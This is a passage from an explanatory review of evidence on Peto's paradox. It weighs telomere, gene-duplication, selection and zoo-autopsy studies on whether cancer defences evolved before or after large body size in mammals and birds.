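The opposite history is also possible. *Convergent adaptation of cellular machineries in the evolution of large body masses* suggests that large and long-lived species independently evolved short telomeres and switched off telomerase, as protection against their higher cancer risk. If so, the ancestor may have had active telomerase, and the telomere limit would have appeared as bodies grew or afterwards.

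Reconstruction from living species cannot easily rule this out, because if many lineages grew large and each independently switched telomerase off, their shared state could look inherited from a common ancestor. Fossils help correct estimates of ancestral body size, but they do not show whether an animal's cells had active telomerase.

Pepke and Eisenberg (2022), in *On the comparative biology of mammalian telomeres*, reanalysed the data of Gomes and colleagues for 57 species and found only weak evidence that telomerase activity is related to body mass. They found a more reliable link between large bodies and short telomeres, which Gomes and colleagues had not reported. In a separate comparison of 22 species, those with longer telomeres had a higher risk of cancer. These results still support telomere shortening as a cancer defence in large animals, but they suggest that telomere length may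 matter more than whether telomerase is active.

*Why are telomeres the length that they are?* (2025) found no clear effect of body mass or lifespan on telomere length across 122 vertebrate species. But the effect of mass seemed to differ between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals, so the overall result does not rule out a pattern among mammals. Active telomerase was associated with longer telomeres in the 58 species with data on both.

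Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. *Linking telomere dynamics to evolution, life history and environmental change* points out that the cells in the Gomes study came from different tissues and grew in different culture media. Age and measurement method can also affect telomere length. This weakens the argument that small species switched telomerase back on because they no longer needed the telomere limit, though it doesn't show that the ancestral mammal had active telomerase.

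### Losing the limit and getting it back

Rodents may have lost this defence, and some may have later regained it. According to Vedelek and colleagues, the common ancestor of rodents switched telomerase back on, and beavers and capybaras reduced it again as they evolved larger bodies. If so, the defence evolved before large bodies in mammals that never lost it, but alongside or after them in beavers and capybaras.

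Very small genetic changes may be enough to switch telomerase on or off. Vedelek and colleagues compared the DNA that controls the telomerase gene in 28 mammals, half of them with active telomerase. In mice and other small rodents, this DNA contains a site where the protein GABPA attaches and helps switch the gene on. Beavers lack a strong version of the site.

The researchers then attached the control DNA to a gene for a light-producing enzyme and put it into cultured cells, which glowed brighter when the control DNA was more active. Changing two letters of the beaver's DNA created a strong GABPA site and raised activity. Changing one letter of the mouse's or rat's DNA destroyed the site and greatly reduced activity. Many human tumors reactivate telomerase through a single-letter change that creates the same kind of site.

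If one or two mutations are enough to restore the telomere limit, a lineage evolving larger bodies might regain it quickly, and any period of extra cancer could be short. However, Vedelek and colleagues had no living beaver cells, so they tested only a fragment of beaver DNA in human, mouse and rat cells. They could not show that losing the site switched off telomerase in beavers, or whether the loss happened before or after beavers became large.

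Pigs and camels are exceptions because they have large bodies but active telomerase. Vedelek and colleagues suggest that these animals rely on other defences. Domestication may also have played a part, since Pepke and Eisenberg found that domesticated species have longer telomeres than wild ones. Either way, some mammals can maintain a large body without the telomere limit, even if their distant ancestors had it.

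## Surveys across mammals: do larger species carry more defence genes?

Elephants, sloths and whales are only a few lineages, and each changed in many ways besides size, so a broader test is to compare many species. If lineages usually gained extra defence genes while or after they evolved larger bodies, species that are larger today should have more of these genes. Surveys of up to 94 mammals have found no such pattern. This is evidence against the idea that lineages usually duplicated defence genes in response to growing larger. It is still consistent with defences evolving first, because small species could then have inherited the same genes.

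### Correcting for shared ancestry

Related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, which makes a simple comparison misleading. In an invented example, ten whale species each have three copies of a gene and ten mouse species each have one. An ordinary regression treats these as 20 independent observations and finds a strong link between size and copy number. But if the whales inherited their copies from one ancestor, the extra copies may have appeared only once, perhaps for a reason unrelated to size.

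The usual remedy is phylogenetic generalised least squares, or PGLS. Like ordinary regression, it fits a line such as

copies = a + b × log(mass) + residual

where b is the change in copy number as mass rises, and the residual is whatever the line leaves unexplained. Ordinary regression assumes that the residuals of different species are independent. PGLS expects close relatives to depart from the line in the same direction, with a correlation of

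λ × (time that two species' ancestors shared ÷ total time since the root of the tree)

Phylogenetic generalised least squares (PGLS) uses a parameter, λ, to set how strongly the residuals of related species are correlated, and estimates it from the data. When λ is 0, the method is ordinary regression. When λ is 1, it assumes the residuals evolved by a random walk along the evolutionary tree, so two species that had the same ancestors for 60 of the 100 million years since the root should have residuals with a correlation of 0.6. Ten closely related whales then count for little more than one observation, and the regression is much less likely to find a reliable slope unless body size and copy number changed together in several lineages. PGLS can show that two traits are correlated, but not which of them changed first.

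### From eight mammals to 94

In an early survey of eight mammals, Caulin and colleagues counted copies of 81 cancer genes, 59 of which were tumor suppressors. They divided the tumor suppressors into caretakers, which prevent or repair DNA damage, and gatekeepers, which stop damaged cells from multiplying. Larger or longer-lived species did not have more of either kind. Heavier species had slightly fewer gatekeepers, but that trend disappeared when the cow was excluded.

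The cow was also the largest animal in the sample, so the survey could not show much about far larger species. It used ordinary regression. Its search counted two copies of a gene as one if they lay within a million DNA letters of each other, so it could have missed adjacent duplicates.

*The evolution of human cancer gene duplications across mammals* (Tollis and colleagues, 2020) covers 548 cancer genes in 63 mammals. Longer-lived species had more copies of these genes, but larger species did not. Extremely long-lived mammals had more caretaker genes in particular. The small, long-lived naked mole-rat had the most cancer-gene copies.

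*Life History Affects Cancer Gene Copy Numbers in Mammalian Genomes* (Schneider-Utaka, 2019) describes an earlier version of the survey in more detail. The survey measured lifespan relative to size, so a species scores 2 if it lives twice as long as expected for its mass. Relative lifespan was most strongly linked to copy number in 43 tumor suppressor genes that can contribute to cancer in people whether the fault is inherited or arises later in life. It accounted for about 54% of the variation in how many copies of these genes a species had. Heavier species had somewhat fewer copies, the opposite of what we would expect if lineages added copies as they evolved larger bodies. The 18 whales and dolphins did not have an unusual number of duplicates.

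A high count of tumor suppressor genes may not mean strong protection, because species with many of them also tended to have many proto-oncogenes, which can drive cancer. The naked mole-rat had the most of both. The counts may partly reflect how easily a genome gains copies of any gene, or how well the search finds genes in that genome. Humans ranked third for tumor suppressors, which Schneider-Utaka expected because the search started from human genes.

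Matthews, Nikoonejad Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence*, looked beyond known cancer genes. They sorted the protein-coding genes of 94 mammals into 29,648 families of related genes and used PGLS to test the families present in more than half of the species. Copy number had no reliable link with body mass or lifespan in any of these families.

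Testing one gene family at a time could miss a small increase spread over many genes, so the researchers also added up the copies in groups of genes with related functions, and in known tumor suppressors as a whole. None of these totals was reliably linked to body mass or lifespan either.

In 15 gene families, species with more copies did have a lower malignancy rate, which is the share of tumors that are malignant, whereas malignancy prevalence is the share of autopsied animals with a malignant tumor. If 20 of 100 autopsied animals have a tumor and eight of the tumors are malignant, the malignancy rate is 40% and the prevalence is 8%. If ten of the healthy animals also had benign tumors, the rate would fall to 27%, but the prevalence would stay at 8%. None of the families was reliably linked to malignancy prevalence, so there is little evidence that extra copies make cancer rarer.

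The best-supported group consisted of 12 genes that restrain the production of TGF-β, a signalling protein. Species with more copies of these genes had a lower malignancy rate, and none of 1,000 randomly chosen groups of similar genes had as strong a link. The reason is unclear. TGF-β suppresses early-stage tumors, so one might expect restraining it to do harm, although advanced tumors often make a lot of it.

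### Which copies to count

The surveys disagree about lifespan, perhaps because they counted different things.

| Survey | Mammals | Did broken copies count? | More copies in larger species? | More copies in longer-lived species? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caulin and colleagues | 8 | No, where known | No | No |
| Tollis and colleagues | 63 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Matthews and colleagues | 94 | No | No | No |

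The counting rule matters because an African elephant has 20 copies of TP53 if retrogenes are included, but only one if they are not. Matthews and colleagues counted only protein-coding genes. They object that earlier studies, including the one that ranked the naked mole-rat first, also counted copies that make no working protein and so cannot serve as spares.

A loose rule for counting gene copies produces errors. Schneider-Utaka counted copies without requiring evidence that cells use them, and found that 87% of the cancer genes had at least one extra copy in some mammal. The figure was 46% in the gene database that Caulin and colleagues used for a separate count of 830 tumor suppressors. Schneider-Utaka's search also returned 2,051 human copies of the gene HMGA2, though people have only one. Schneider-Utaka removed that gene and two others with similar errors.

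But a strict rule may leave out real defences. Elephant cells use TP53 retrogene 12 and the repaired gene LIF6, although both descend from damaged copies. Matthews and colleagues also had no ready-made protein list for nearly half of the genomes they collected, so they transferred gene positions from a close relative. This could miss a duplicate the relative lacks.

The disagreement is less likely to come from how lifespan was measured, because Matthews and colleagues tested lifespan with body mass held constant, which is close to Schneider-Utaka's relative lifespan. If the link with lifespan depends on copies that make no protein, it is weak evidence that long-lived mammals evolved extra defences. The result for body size is more secure because both rules give the same answer.

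### If small species inherited the same defences

We would expect this lack of a link with body size if lineages gained their defences early and kept them. Suppose an ancestor weighing 1 kg gained two extra copies of a tumor suppressor, and its descendants now range from 20 grams to five tonnes. If they all kept the extra copies, a survey would find three copies in every species and no link with mass, even if no lineage could have grown large without the extra two.

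Caulin and colleagues found that LIF, a gene with a partly similar history, has five copies in the African elephant, seven in the rock hyrax and three in the lesser hedgehog tenrec. They inferred that it had begun to duplicate before these lines split, and concluded that it probably does not explain Peto's paradox. An early duplication shared with small relatives cannot explain why elephants are better protected than hyraxes, but it is what one would expect if defences evolved before large bodies. However, the elephant's useful copy, LIF6, seems to have started working only later.

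Many defences are much older than mammals. *Comparative study of the evolution of cancer gene duplications across fish* notes that some tumor suppressors and proto-oncogenes date back to the beginnings of multicellular life. Surveys that count extra copies don't measure these shared genes, because every species has them.

The lack of a link between body size and copies of tumor-suppressor genes in these surveys does not confirm that defences came first. The same result would be expected if extra copies had never mattered much, or if large species had improved their defences in other ways. And if defences did come first, a link with size could still appear if small species later lost copies they did not need.

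Total gene counts are also too crude to detect one or two extra genes, which is how many Nunney estimates a hyrax-like ancestor would need to evolve into an elephant. In Schneider-Utaka's survey, the average number of copies per tumor suppressor ranged from 1.34 in the rock hyrax to 2.39 in the naked mole-rat. Across roughly 240 genes, that is a difference of about 250 copies, which would make one or two useful ones hard to detect.

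Testing each gene separately avoids this problem, but it works only if many lineages duplicated the same gene. The lack of extra TP53 copies in whales suggests that this may not have happened. Caulin and colleagues found eight copies of another tumor suppressor, MAL, in the horse. The only other mammal in their database with an extra copy was a small bat.

The surveys are therefore strongest as evidence against a general rule that lineages add tumor suppressors in proportion to their increase in body size, whether during that increase or after it. They are still compatible with a few decisive gene duplications, different in each lineage and occurring at any point in its history.

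### Changed genes on the elephant branch

Selection can also improve a gene without duplicating it. *Contrasting Patterns of Rapid Molecular Evolution within the p53 Network* reports signs that selection favoured changes in the elephant TP53 gene.

Bowman and Lynch (2024), in *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions*, looked for signs of selection for protein changes in 13,310 genes from 261 placental mammals. In the elephant lineage, 496 genes had such signs. They classed 660 genes with weaker signs as rapidly evolving. Genes involved in cell death, DNA repair and the control of cell division were more common among these than expected by chance.

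Many of the individual genes may be false positives. Testing 13,310 genes at a 5% threshold would allow about 665 false positives, more than the 496 genes that passed, although the tests are conservative and probably produce fewer. Bowman and Lynch also compared their results with an earlier study of 12 species. Of the genes identified in that study, they had tested 492, and only 32 (6.5%) passed again. This is not far above the 3.7% pass rate for all genes.

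The link with cancer depends partly on which processes Bowman and Lynch tested. They began with processes they had chosen for their relevance to cancer. When they tested the 496 genes without choosing processes in advance, only four stood out, and merging overlapping ones left only the regulation of EGFR, a receptor that stimulates cell growth and drives many cancers when overactive. The rapidly evolving genes stood out mostly for immune functions. Some immune genes help to fight tumors, but they may also evolve quickly because pathogens do.

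Even if selection favoured all these changes, the study cannot show whether they came before or after the increase in body size, because it treats the whole path from the ancestor that elephants share with hyraxes and manatees to the living African savanna elephant as one branch. The part of that branch before African and Asian elephants separated lasted about 53 million years.

### Protein changes and tumors in 109 species

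A larger study, *Indirect genomic effects shape cancer risk across species* (Butler, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), compared changes within 14,189 genes to tumor records across 66 mammals and 43 birds. Earlier work had found that species whose bodies grew quickly have fewer malignant tumors than expected for their size, and the researchers looked for genes that might be responsible. For each gene, they estimated how much protein-changing and silent mutation had accumulated between the root of the evolutionary tree and each living species. They then tested whether either amount predicted benign or malignant tumors, after accounting for body mass, the number of autopsies and shared ancestry.

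In 3,206 genes, the amount of protein change had a reliable link with tumor prevalence. In 2,666 of these, or 83%, species with more protein change had fewer tumors. Silent change was reliably linked with tumor prevalence in 3,637 genes, but for 3,451 of them, species with more silent change had more tumors. Butler and colleagues describe this as a tug-of-war, in which background mutation makes tumors more common and selection on proteins makes them rarer.

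The two patterns may really be one. In genes where both links were reliable, their strengths were almost equal and opposite. Ignoring the scaling of the variables, the model then contains

−b × log(protein changes) + b × log(silent changes) = −b × log(protein changes ÷ silent changes)

where b is the strength of the link. In other words, species with a higher ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations have fewer tumors. As with the repair genes of heavy mammals, this may reflect weaker selection rather than better proteins.

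The results for the 2,666 genes are also not independent, because they all come from the same 109 species and tumor records. A trait that affects the whole genome, such as population size or mutation rate, could therefore push thousands of genes in the same direction. Butler and colleagues checked one such possibility by adding lifespan to the model, and the results stayed similar.

Known cancer genes do not stand out in the results, although we might expect them to if the pattern came from selection against cancer. On each of three lists of genes involved in human cancer, either kind of change was reliably linked to tumors in 33% to 35% of the genes, compared with 37% of all the genes tested (5,180 out of 14,189).

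A companion test in *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* (Formenti, Absolon and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. It covered 1,169 human cancer genes in 43 birds and 66 mammals. The amount of protein change was reliably linked to tumor prevalence in 149 of these genes, and in 125 of those, species with more change had fewer tumors. That share, 84%, is almost the same as the 83% for genes in general. The test used much the same method as the larger study, and Butler is an author of both, so it is not independent confirmation.

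### Do the genes act through body size?

Butler and colleagues also drew 11 diagrams of how the gene changes might affect tumors, with arrows standing for causes. In some, changes in a gene affect body size, which affects tumors. In others, the changes affect tumors directly, or both directly and through body size.

Each diagram implies predictions that the data can contradict. For example, if a gene affects tumors only through body size, changes in that gene should not predict tumors among species of the same size. Butler and colleagues kept the eight diagrams whose predictions held in more than half of the genes they tested. For each gene, they then chose the diagram that best balanced accuracy against complexity.

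Among the 1,276 genes whose proteins changed more in species with fewer tumors, the diagram that most often fitted best was the one in which the gene affects tumors only through body size. It fitted best for 368 genes, or 29%. Butler and colleagues conclude that evolution often reduced tumors through genes that shape body size rather than genes that suppress tumors directly.

However, the same diagram was the most common best fit among randomly chosen genes with no reliable link to tumors (224 of 445, or 50%), so it is not distinctive of protective genes. The result is also hard to reconcile with the first part of the study. Butler and colleagues selected the original genes because their changes predicted tumors even after accounting for body size, which should not happen if the genes affect tumors only through size.

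Larger species tend to have more tumors, so changes in a gene can reduce tumors through body size only by making bodies smaller. A gene that works this way would not be a defence that lets animals grow larger, either.

The arrow from gene to body size does not mean that the gene changed first. Consider two diagrams:

- gene → body size → tumors
- gene ← body size → tumors

Under both diagrams, the gene's changes and tumors are related across species, but not among species of the same size. The second diagram is compatible with large bodies evolving first, since an increase in body size could alter which gene changes selection favours. Data on living species alone cannot distinguish between the two diagrams.

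The amounts of gene change also don't show when the changes happened, because each is a total for the whole path from the root of the tree to the living species. Twenty changes before a lineage evolved larger bodies give the same total as twenty changes afterwards.

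## Autopsy records: lineages that changed size fast have less cancer

Gene counts are only indirect evidence of protection, so biologists also compare cancer rates across species. In February 2025, Butler and colleagues reported that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size unusually fast have fewer malignant tumors than other species of the same mass. Another team reanalysed the data and did not find this pattern. Even if the pattern is real, it does not show whether defences evolved before, after or alongside the changes in size, because any of these orders could produce it.

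### Tumors in 263 species

The tumor records came from *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), for which Zachary Compton and others assembled 16,049 autopsies of 292 species, mostly from zoos and aquariums. The share of animals with a tumor of any kind ranged from under 0.4% in the black-footed penguin to 63% in the ferret. Malignant tumors were more common in heavier species, but only after the researchers adjusted for the length of pregnancy. Species with longer pregnancies had fewer tumors, and large mammals tend to have long pregnancies, so the two effects partly offset each other.

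Butler and colleagues suspected that the usual analysis was hiding a simpler link. Most earlier studies had turned each species' records into a percentage and then treated the percentage as a trait that evolves. But a percentage can also change because vets carry out more autopsies, which has nothing to do with evolution. Butler and colleagues therefore predicted the number of tumors directly, using Poisson regression, a method designed for counts. In simplified form, their model is

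expected tumors = A × n^c × D^b × R^g

where n is the number of autopsies, D is body mass, and R is the pathwise rate, a measure of how much a species' ancestors changed in size. A is a constant that differs between birds and mammals, and the data determine the exponents b, c and g. The full model also allows for close relatives having similar tumor rates.

The study had both tumor records and body sizes for 263 species: 90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians. It used body length for the lizards, snakes and amphibians because few published masses exist. It left out 11 species that fitted the model very badly, including the ferret, the budgerigar and the brown rat, but the results were similar with those species included.

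Without the pathwise rate, the exponent for body mass in birds and mammals was 0.126 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.221). At that exponent, a species 1,000 times as heavy as another would have about 2.4 times as much malignancy (1,000^0.126 ≈ 2.4). Longer reptiles and amphibians also had more malignant tumors.

### What the pathwise rate measures

Branch lengths on an ordinary dated tree represent time, so every living species is the same distance from the root. Butler and colleagues used trees on which other researchers had stretched the branches where body size changed more than expected for the elapsed time. A living species' pathwise rate is the sum of the branch lengths from the root to that species on the stretched tree.

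Despite its name, the pathwise rate is a total over a lineage's whole history, not the speed of any one change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lineage is 100 million years old. It changed size at the ordinary rate for 90 million years and six times as fast for the other 10 million, so those 10 count as 60. Its pathwise rate is 90 + 60 = 150, compared with 100 for a lineage of the same age that never sped up.

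In birds and mammals, the exponent for the pathwise rate was −0.811 (95% interval −1.463 to −0.213). Doubling the pathwise rate corresponds to about 43% less malignancy in species of the same mass, with an interval of 14% to 64%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Butler and colleagues used a single middle value for each species from 10,000 possible trees and treated it as exact.

Including the pathwise rate also made the effect of body mass steeper. The exponent rose from 0.126 to 0.158, so a species 1,000 times as heavy would have about three times the malignancy at an equal pathwise rate. Large species tend to have high pathwise rates, which go with lower risk, so a model without those rates underestimates how much risk rises with size.

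Butler and colleagues estimate that fast size evolution goes with a 56% reduction in predicted malignancy for the Asian elephant and a 12% reduction for the long-haired fruit bat, which is more than 30,000 times smaller. Both figures are predictions from the model, not comparisons between real groups of animals. Butler and colleagues add that the elephant has the malignancy expected of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. But with their exponent of 0.158, an animal would have to be about 180 times smaller than the elephant, or roughly 20 kg, to have 56% less malignancy.

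The model explained 69% of the variation in tumor counts with the pathwise rate and 45% without it. Both percentages are inflated because they include the effect of the number of autopsies, and more autopsies will find more tumors. The model also predicted some species poorly. Naked mole-rats had much less malignancy than their size and pathwise rate would suggest, and budgerigars had much more.

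Among reptiles and amphibians, the estimated effect was the opposite, with more malignancy in lineages that had changed size fast, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Butler and colleagues speculate that the result differs because many of these animals can regrow lost tissue, which would be harder if their bodies controlled cell growth as strictly as birds and mammals do. A simpler possibility is that 94 species, many with few records, are not enough to show an effect in either direction.

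### Malignant tumors but not benign ones

Lower tumor rates in lineages that changed size fast could have causes other than selection against cancer. For example, vets might examine some kinds of animal less thoroughly, or some lineages might have slower cell division for unrelated reasons. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly in *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors* by analyzing benign and malignant tumors separately.

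A benign tumor does not invade other tissue or spread, so it seldom stops an animal from breeding. If natural selection caused the lower rates, it should have reduced malignant tumors much more than benign ones. Poor detection or slow cell division would probably lower the recorded rates of both.

| Type of tumor | Exponent for pathwise rate | 95% interval | Effect of doubling the pathwise rate |
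|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | −0.944 | −1.590 to −0.301 | 48% fewer |
| Benign | −0.210 | −0.760 to 0.356 | 14% fewer, but possibly no effect |

Benign and malignant tumors were both more common in species with greater body mass, but only malignant tumors were reliably less common in lineages with a higher pathwise rate of body-size change. This is the best evidence in the autopsy records that selection was involved. Asian elephants roughly fit the pattern, since about 41% have tumors but far fewer have malignant ones.

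These results do not establish that the two effects differ, even though one is reliable and the other is not. Their intervals overlap widely, and if the two estimates were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Butler and colleagues report no direct test of the difference.

If the contrast is real, it also narrows down the kind of defence involved. Butler and colleagues suggest that selection acted on processes such as the spread of tumors through the body, not on the runaway cell division that all tumors share. Many tumor suppressors work at the earlier stage. An extra copy of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying should make benign tumors rarer too, so these results do not obviously support the idea that gene duplications protected lineages that evolved larger bodies. Extra copies of a gene like TP53 could still fit the results if they mostly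 kill cells already becoming malignant.

In the same study, birds from lineages that split into new species quickly had more tumors of both kinds. For malignant tumors, this roughly cancelled the benefit of a high pathwise rate. Mammals showed no such link. Butler and colleagues suggest that rearranged chromosomes, which can help separate new species, may also destabilise the compact genomes of birds.

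### Other methods give other answers

In *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (February 2026), Compton, Boddy and colleagues reanalysed the records for 87 mammals and 76 birds. They found no reliable link between pathwise rate and malignancy in either group, and none between the formation of new species and tumors. They call Butler and colleagues' method "deeply flawed".

Their main objection is that the model adds or subtracts a fixed number of tumors for each species, however many autopsies the species has. That would be a serious error, but a standard Poisson regression does not work this way. It uses a logarithmic scale, so body mass and pathwise rate multiply the expected number of tumors, as the formula above shows, and their effect grows with the number of autopsies.

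A related but better-founded worry is that Butler and colleagues estimated the exponent c from the data. It should be 1, because twice as many autopsies should turn up twice as many tumors. If the estimate is not 1, a species' cancer rate in the model depends on how many animals the vets examined, which could distort the other exponents.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Compton and colleagues went back to percentages, which they transformed mathematically to try to make them behave more like ordinary measurements. Lynch had argued in his commentary on the first Butler paper that regressions of this kind are unsuitable for cancer data, because they assume a bell-shaped distribution and many species have no recorded cancers. Compton and colleagues also tested birds and mammals separately, whereas Butler and colleagues estimated one exponent for both. Separate tests make a real effect harder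 to detect. The reanalysis therefore does not show that the link is absent, but the link is not secure, because it disappears under a reasonable alternative method.

Studies also disagree about whether larger species get more cancer. Lynch counts five studies that used four methods on three types of data and reached two opposite conclusions. An early survey of 36 mammals used a regression that ignored how the species are related. A later survey of 1,060 species used individual counts, as Butler and colleagues did, but found a link with size only in amphibians. When *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* applied that survey's method to its own mammal data, a link with body mass appeared.

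In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed several of these data sets with a single method. For each species, their model estimates the chance that an autopsied animal has a tumor. Like Butler and colleagues' model, it gives more weight to a species with 300 autopsies than to one with 20.

They also tested how much the results depend on which species have many autopsies. They kept each species' tumor rate fixed, shuffled the autopsy counts among the species, and reran the analysis, repeating this 50 times for each data set.

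| Data | Link with body mass | Shuffled versions with a reliable link |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumors in mammals | More in larger species | 84% |
| Malignant tumors in amphibians | More in larger species | 100%, but of very different strengths |
| Malignant tumors in birds | No reliable link | 16% or 24%, depending on the data set |
| Risk of dying of cancer in mammals | Lower in larger species | 90% |
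| Incidence of cancer death in mammals, allowing for animals that left the records early | Lower in larger species | 60% |

The mammal result broadly supports Butler and colleagues, but the bird result does not. They had combined the two groups because their exponents did not differ reliably. The exponents are so uncertain that the lack of a reliable difference is weak evidence that birds and mammals follow the same rule, and mammals may account for most of the combined effect.

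Even in mammals, the link between mass and malignancy became unreliable when Dujon and colleagues let the effect of mass depend on lifespan. They also found no link in a smaller data set of 37 mammals. They conclude that the evidence can neither confirm nor reject Peto's paradox. They did not test the pathwise rate, so their work casts doubt on the data behind the pathwise-rate finding but does not contradict it.

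### A threefold rise where cell numbers predict far more

Butler and colleagues presented their result as a refutation of Peto's paradox. Simons replies that the rise in cancer is far too small to refute the paradox. In their data, malignancy increased from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass increased about 3,000-fold.

To illustrate what cell numbers alone would predict, Simons uses the formula

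P = 1 − (1 − p)^C

where P is the chance that an animal gets cancer, p is the chance that any one cell becomes malignant, and C is the number of cells. If p is one in a million, an animal with 10,000 cells has a 1% chance of cancer and one with three million cells has a 95% chance. A 300-fold difference in size is enough to take cancer from rare to almost universal. Real animals have vastly more cells than this and need several mutations per tumor, but under the multistage model their risk should still rise in proportion to cell number until it approaches 100%.

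Lifespan makes the mismatch larger. Under Peto's sixth-power rule, a species that lives twice as long should have 64 times the risk. When Butler and colleagues added maximum lifespan to their model for birds and mammals, their best estimate was that malignancy fell slightly as lifespan increased, and the top of the 95% interval was a 26% rise per doubling of lifespan. Either long-lived species have much better protection than short-lived ones, or the rule greatly overstates the effect of age.

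Lynch accepts both readings. The claim that size makes no difference is strictly false, but the paradox holds in a looser sense, because cancer risk rises less than size alone would predict. The looser sense is the relevant one for the order of events. Large birds and mammals have extra defences, and the small remaining rise in cancer risk suggests that these defences do not quite keep up with size.

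We would expect that shortfall under any of the three orders, even if defences had unlimited time to catch up with size. Selection stops improving a defence once the remaining cancers reduce an animal's number of offspring by less than the improvement would. The slightly higher cancer rate in large species therefore doesn't show that size came first.

### Zoo animals and small samples

Amy Boddy, one of the biologists who published the tumor data, welcomed the first Butler paper but warned that some species had only 20 autopsies. If 10% of a species' animals have malignant tumors, a sample of 20 will include none of them about 12% of the time. Half of the mammal species in *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* had 41 autopsies or fewer, and half of the bird species had 32 or fewer.

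Compton and colleagues cite two studies of Asian elephants that agree closely on tumors of all kinds, at 40.9% and 41.4%, but differ widely on malignant tumors, at 0.4% and 14.6%. Butler and colleagues drew their records from the source of the 0.4% figure. They found less malignancy in Asian elephants than their model predicted, but not exceptionally little.

Boddy adds that African elephants have very few reported tumors. The pathwise rate cannot explain this difference between African and Asian elephants, because the two species share almost all of their history since the earliest mammals and so their rates must be nearly the same.

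Life in a zoo may also bias the comparison between large and small species. Captivity protects animals from predators and hunger, and it extends the lives of short-lived species proportionally more than those of long-lived ones. Small mammals in zoos may therefore get cancers that few of them would live long enough to get in the wild. This would make the rise in cancer with body size look flatter than it is in nature. Diet, inactivity and pollution could raise cancer rates in animals of any size.

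Butler and colleagues checked whether age at death explained their results and found no reliable effect. However, they had enough data on age for only 12 bird species and 49 mammal species, and they used one typical age for each. Thomas and Dujon, two evolutionary biologists who commented on the paper, list lifespan and other causes of death among the biases that could remain. They also stress that the whole result depends on debatable statistical choices.

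Boddy wanted the same analysis done for deaths from cancer, because a tumor found in a dead animal may not have killed it. The reanalysis by Dujon and colleagues later found that larger mammals were slightly less likely to die of cancer, even though they were slightly more likely to have a malignant tumor. Large animals may survive tumors that would kill small ones, since a tumor of a given weight does less harm in a bigger body. Zoos may also take better care of large animals than of small ones.

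Tumor counts are only indirect evidence of past selection, because tumors affect selection only when they reduce the number of offspring. If large mammals tolerate malignant tumors better than small ones do, their defences may be stronger than their tumor counts suggest. Part of that protection may come from being large, and that part would have arrived with the large body without evolving separately.

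### What each order would need

Good defences in large animals alone can't explain the link with pathwise rate, because Butler and colleagues compared species of equal mass. Two mammals might both weigh 10 kg, one from a lineage that has always been about that size and the other from one that grew quickly from 100 grams. If defences simply matched present size, both would get the same amount of cancer. The second apparently gets less, so it must have more protection than its present size requires.

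If defences came first, some lineages had strong protection before their bodies changed size, perhaps by chance or because they lived long. Cancer then limited their size less, so they evolved larger bodies faster than other lineages did. They would therefore have both a high pathwise rate and a low cancer rate. This explanation requires that cancer was one of the main limits on how fast body size could increase, and that some surplus protection remained after the increase. It does not apply to lineages that shrank quickly, because an animal needs no extra defences to become smaller.

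Butler and colleagues suggest that larger bodies and better control over cell growth evolved together, with the first driving the second. But defences that rose exactly in step with size would leave no surplus protection. A surplus would have to come from defences that arrive in large steps, so that each new one protects a body bigger than the current one, or from lineages that grew, gained defences and later shrank without losing them.

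The same correlation could arise if large bodies evolved before the defences. Rapid growth would have to cause so much early cancer that selection strongly favoured new defences, and these would have to become more powerful than necessary. That would take time. A lineage that had just grown larger would have a high pathwise rate and more cancer than expected, the opposite of what Butler and colleagues found. If the negative link is real, it is evidence against many living birds and mammals having defences that still lag behind their body size, but not against a lag that ended millions of years ago.

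The missing lineages described earlier could also explain the link between fast size change and less cancer, whichever order defences and large bodies evolved in, if lineages that grew fast without good defences died out.

The pathwise rate also ignores the direction of change. It treats a tenfold decrease in mass like a tenfold increase, so a lineage that grows and then shrinks back has a high rate despite no overall change. Compton and colleagues predict that shrinking lineages have surplus defences, while the defences of growing lineages lag behind their size. Combining the two could produce a negative link between the rate and cancer even if every growing lineage went through a period of extra cancer.

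Butler and colleagues partly answer this with their finding that larger species tend to have higher pathwise rates, so fast changes must have led to large bodies more often than to small ones. But this is only a tendency, and the species that shrank could still strongly influence the result.

How much inherited defences could contribute depends on how long they last once they are no longer needed. Erten and colleagues simulated bird ancestors as they shrank. In the simulations, strong defences lengthened life but reduced the number of young an animal produced each year. When useful mutations were reasonably common and defences greatly reduced the number of young, the small descendants lost much of their ancestors' protection. When useful mutations were rare, the descendants kept the old defences and had less cancer, but fewer offspring than they could have had.

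In the simulations, protection against cancer remained useful to small animals that could fly, because escaping predators lets them live longer. Faster metabolism had a similar effect, because Erten and colleagues assumed that it makes cells become cancerous sooner. A small animal with strong defences may therefore still need them, and not merely have inherited them from its ancestors.

However, this case of shrinking cannot explain the pathwise result among birds. The bird tree starts with the common ancestor of living birds, after most of the shrinking had happened, so the dinosaur stage adds nothing to any bird's score. Later shrinking within birds and mammals could still affect the results.

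If size came first, extra cancer should appear only in lineages that grew recently, but the pathwise rate gives a burst of growth one million years ago the same weight as one 50 million years ago. A better test would score growth and shrinkage separately and record when each change happened. The gene-level follow-up by Butler and colleagues does not do this, because it also adds up changes over a species' whole history.

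## Experiments and recent size changes: one without the other

Elephants have both large bodies and extra cancer defences, and hyraxes have neither, so comparing them cannot show what happens to an animal that has only one. Geneticists have given laboratory mice extra tumor suppressors without making them larger. Dog breeders have produced giant breeds in too little time for many new defences to evolve. On some islands, elephants shrank to about the size of a pony after their ancestors had evolved defences for a body of several tonnes.

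The mouse experiments suggest that a small animal can carry an extra defence with little visible harm, so defences could have evolved first. Cancer becomes more common as dogs get larger, but giant breeds die too young for the full effect to appear. The dwarf elephants could show whether extra defences last after a species shrinks, but nobody appears to have counted their tumor-suppressor genes.

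### Mice with a spare tumor suppressor

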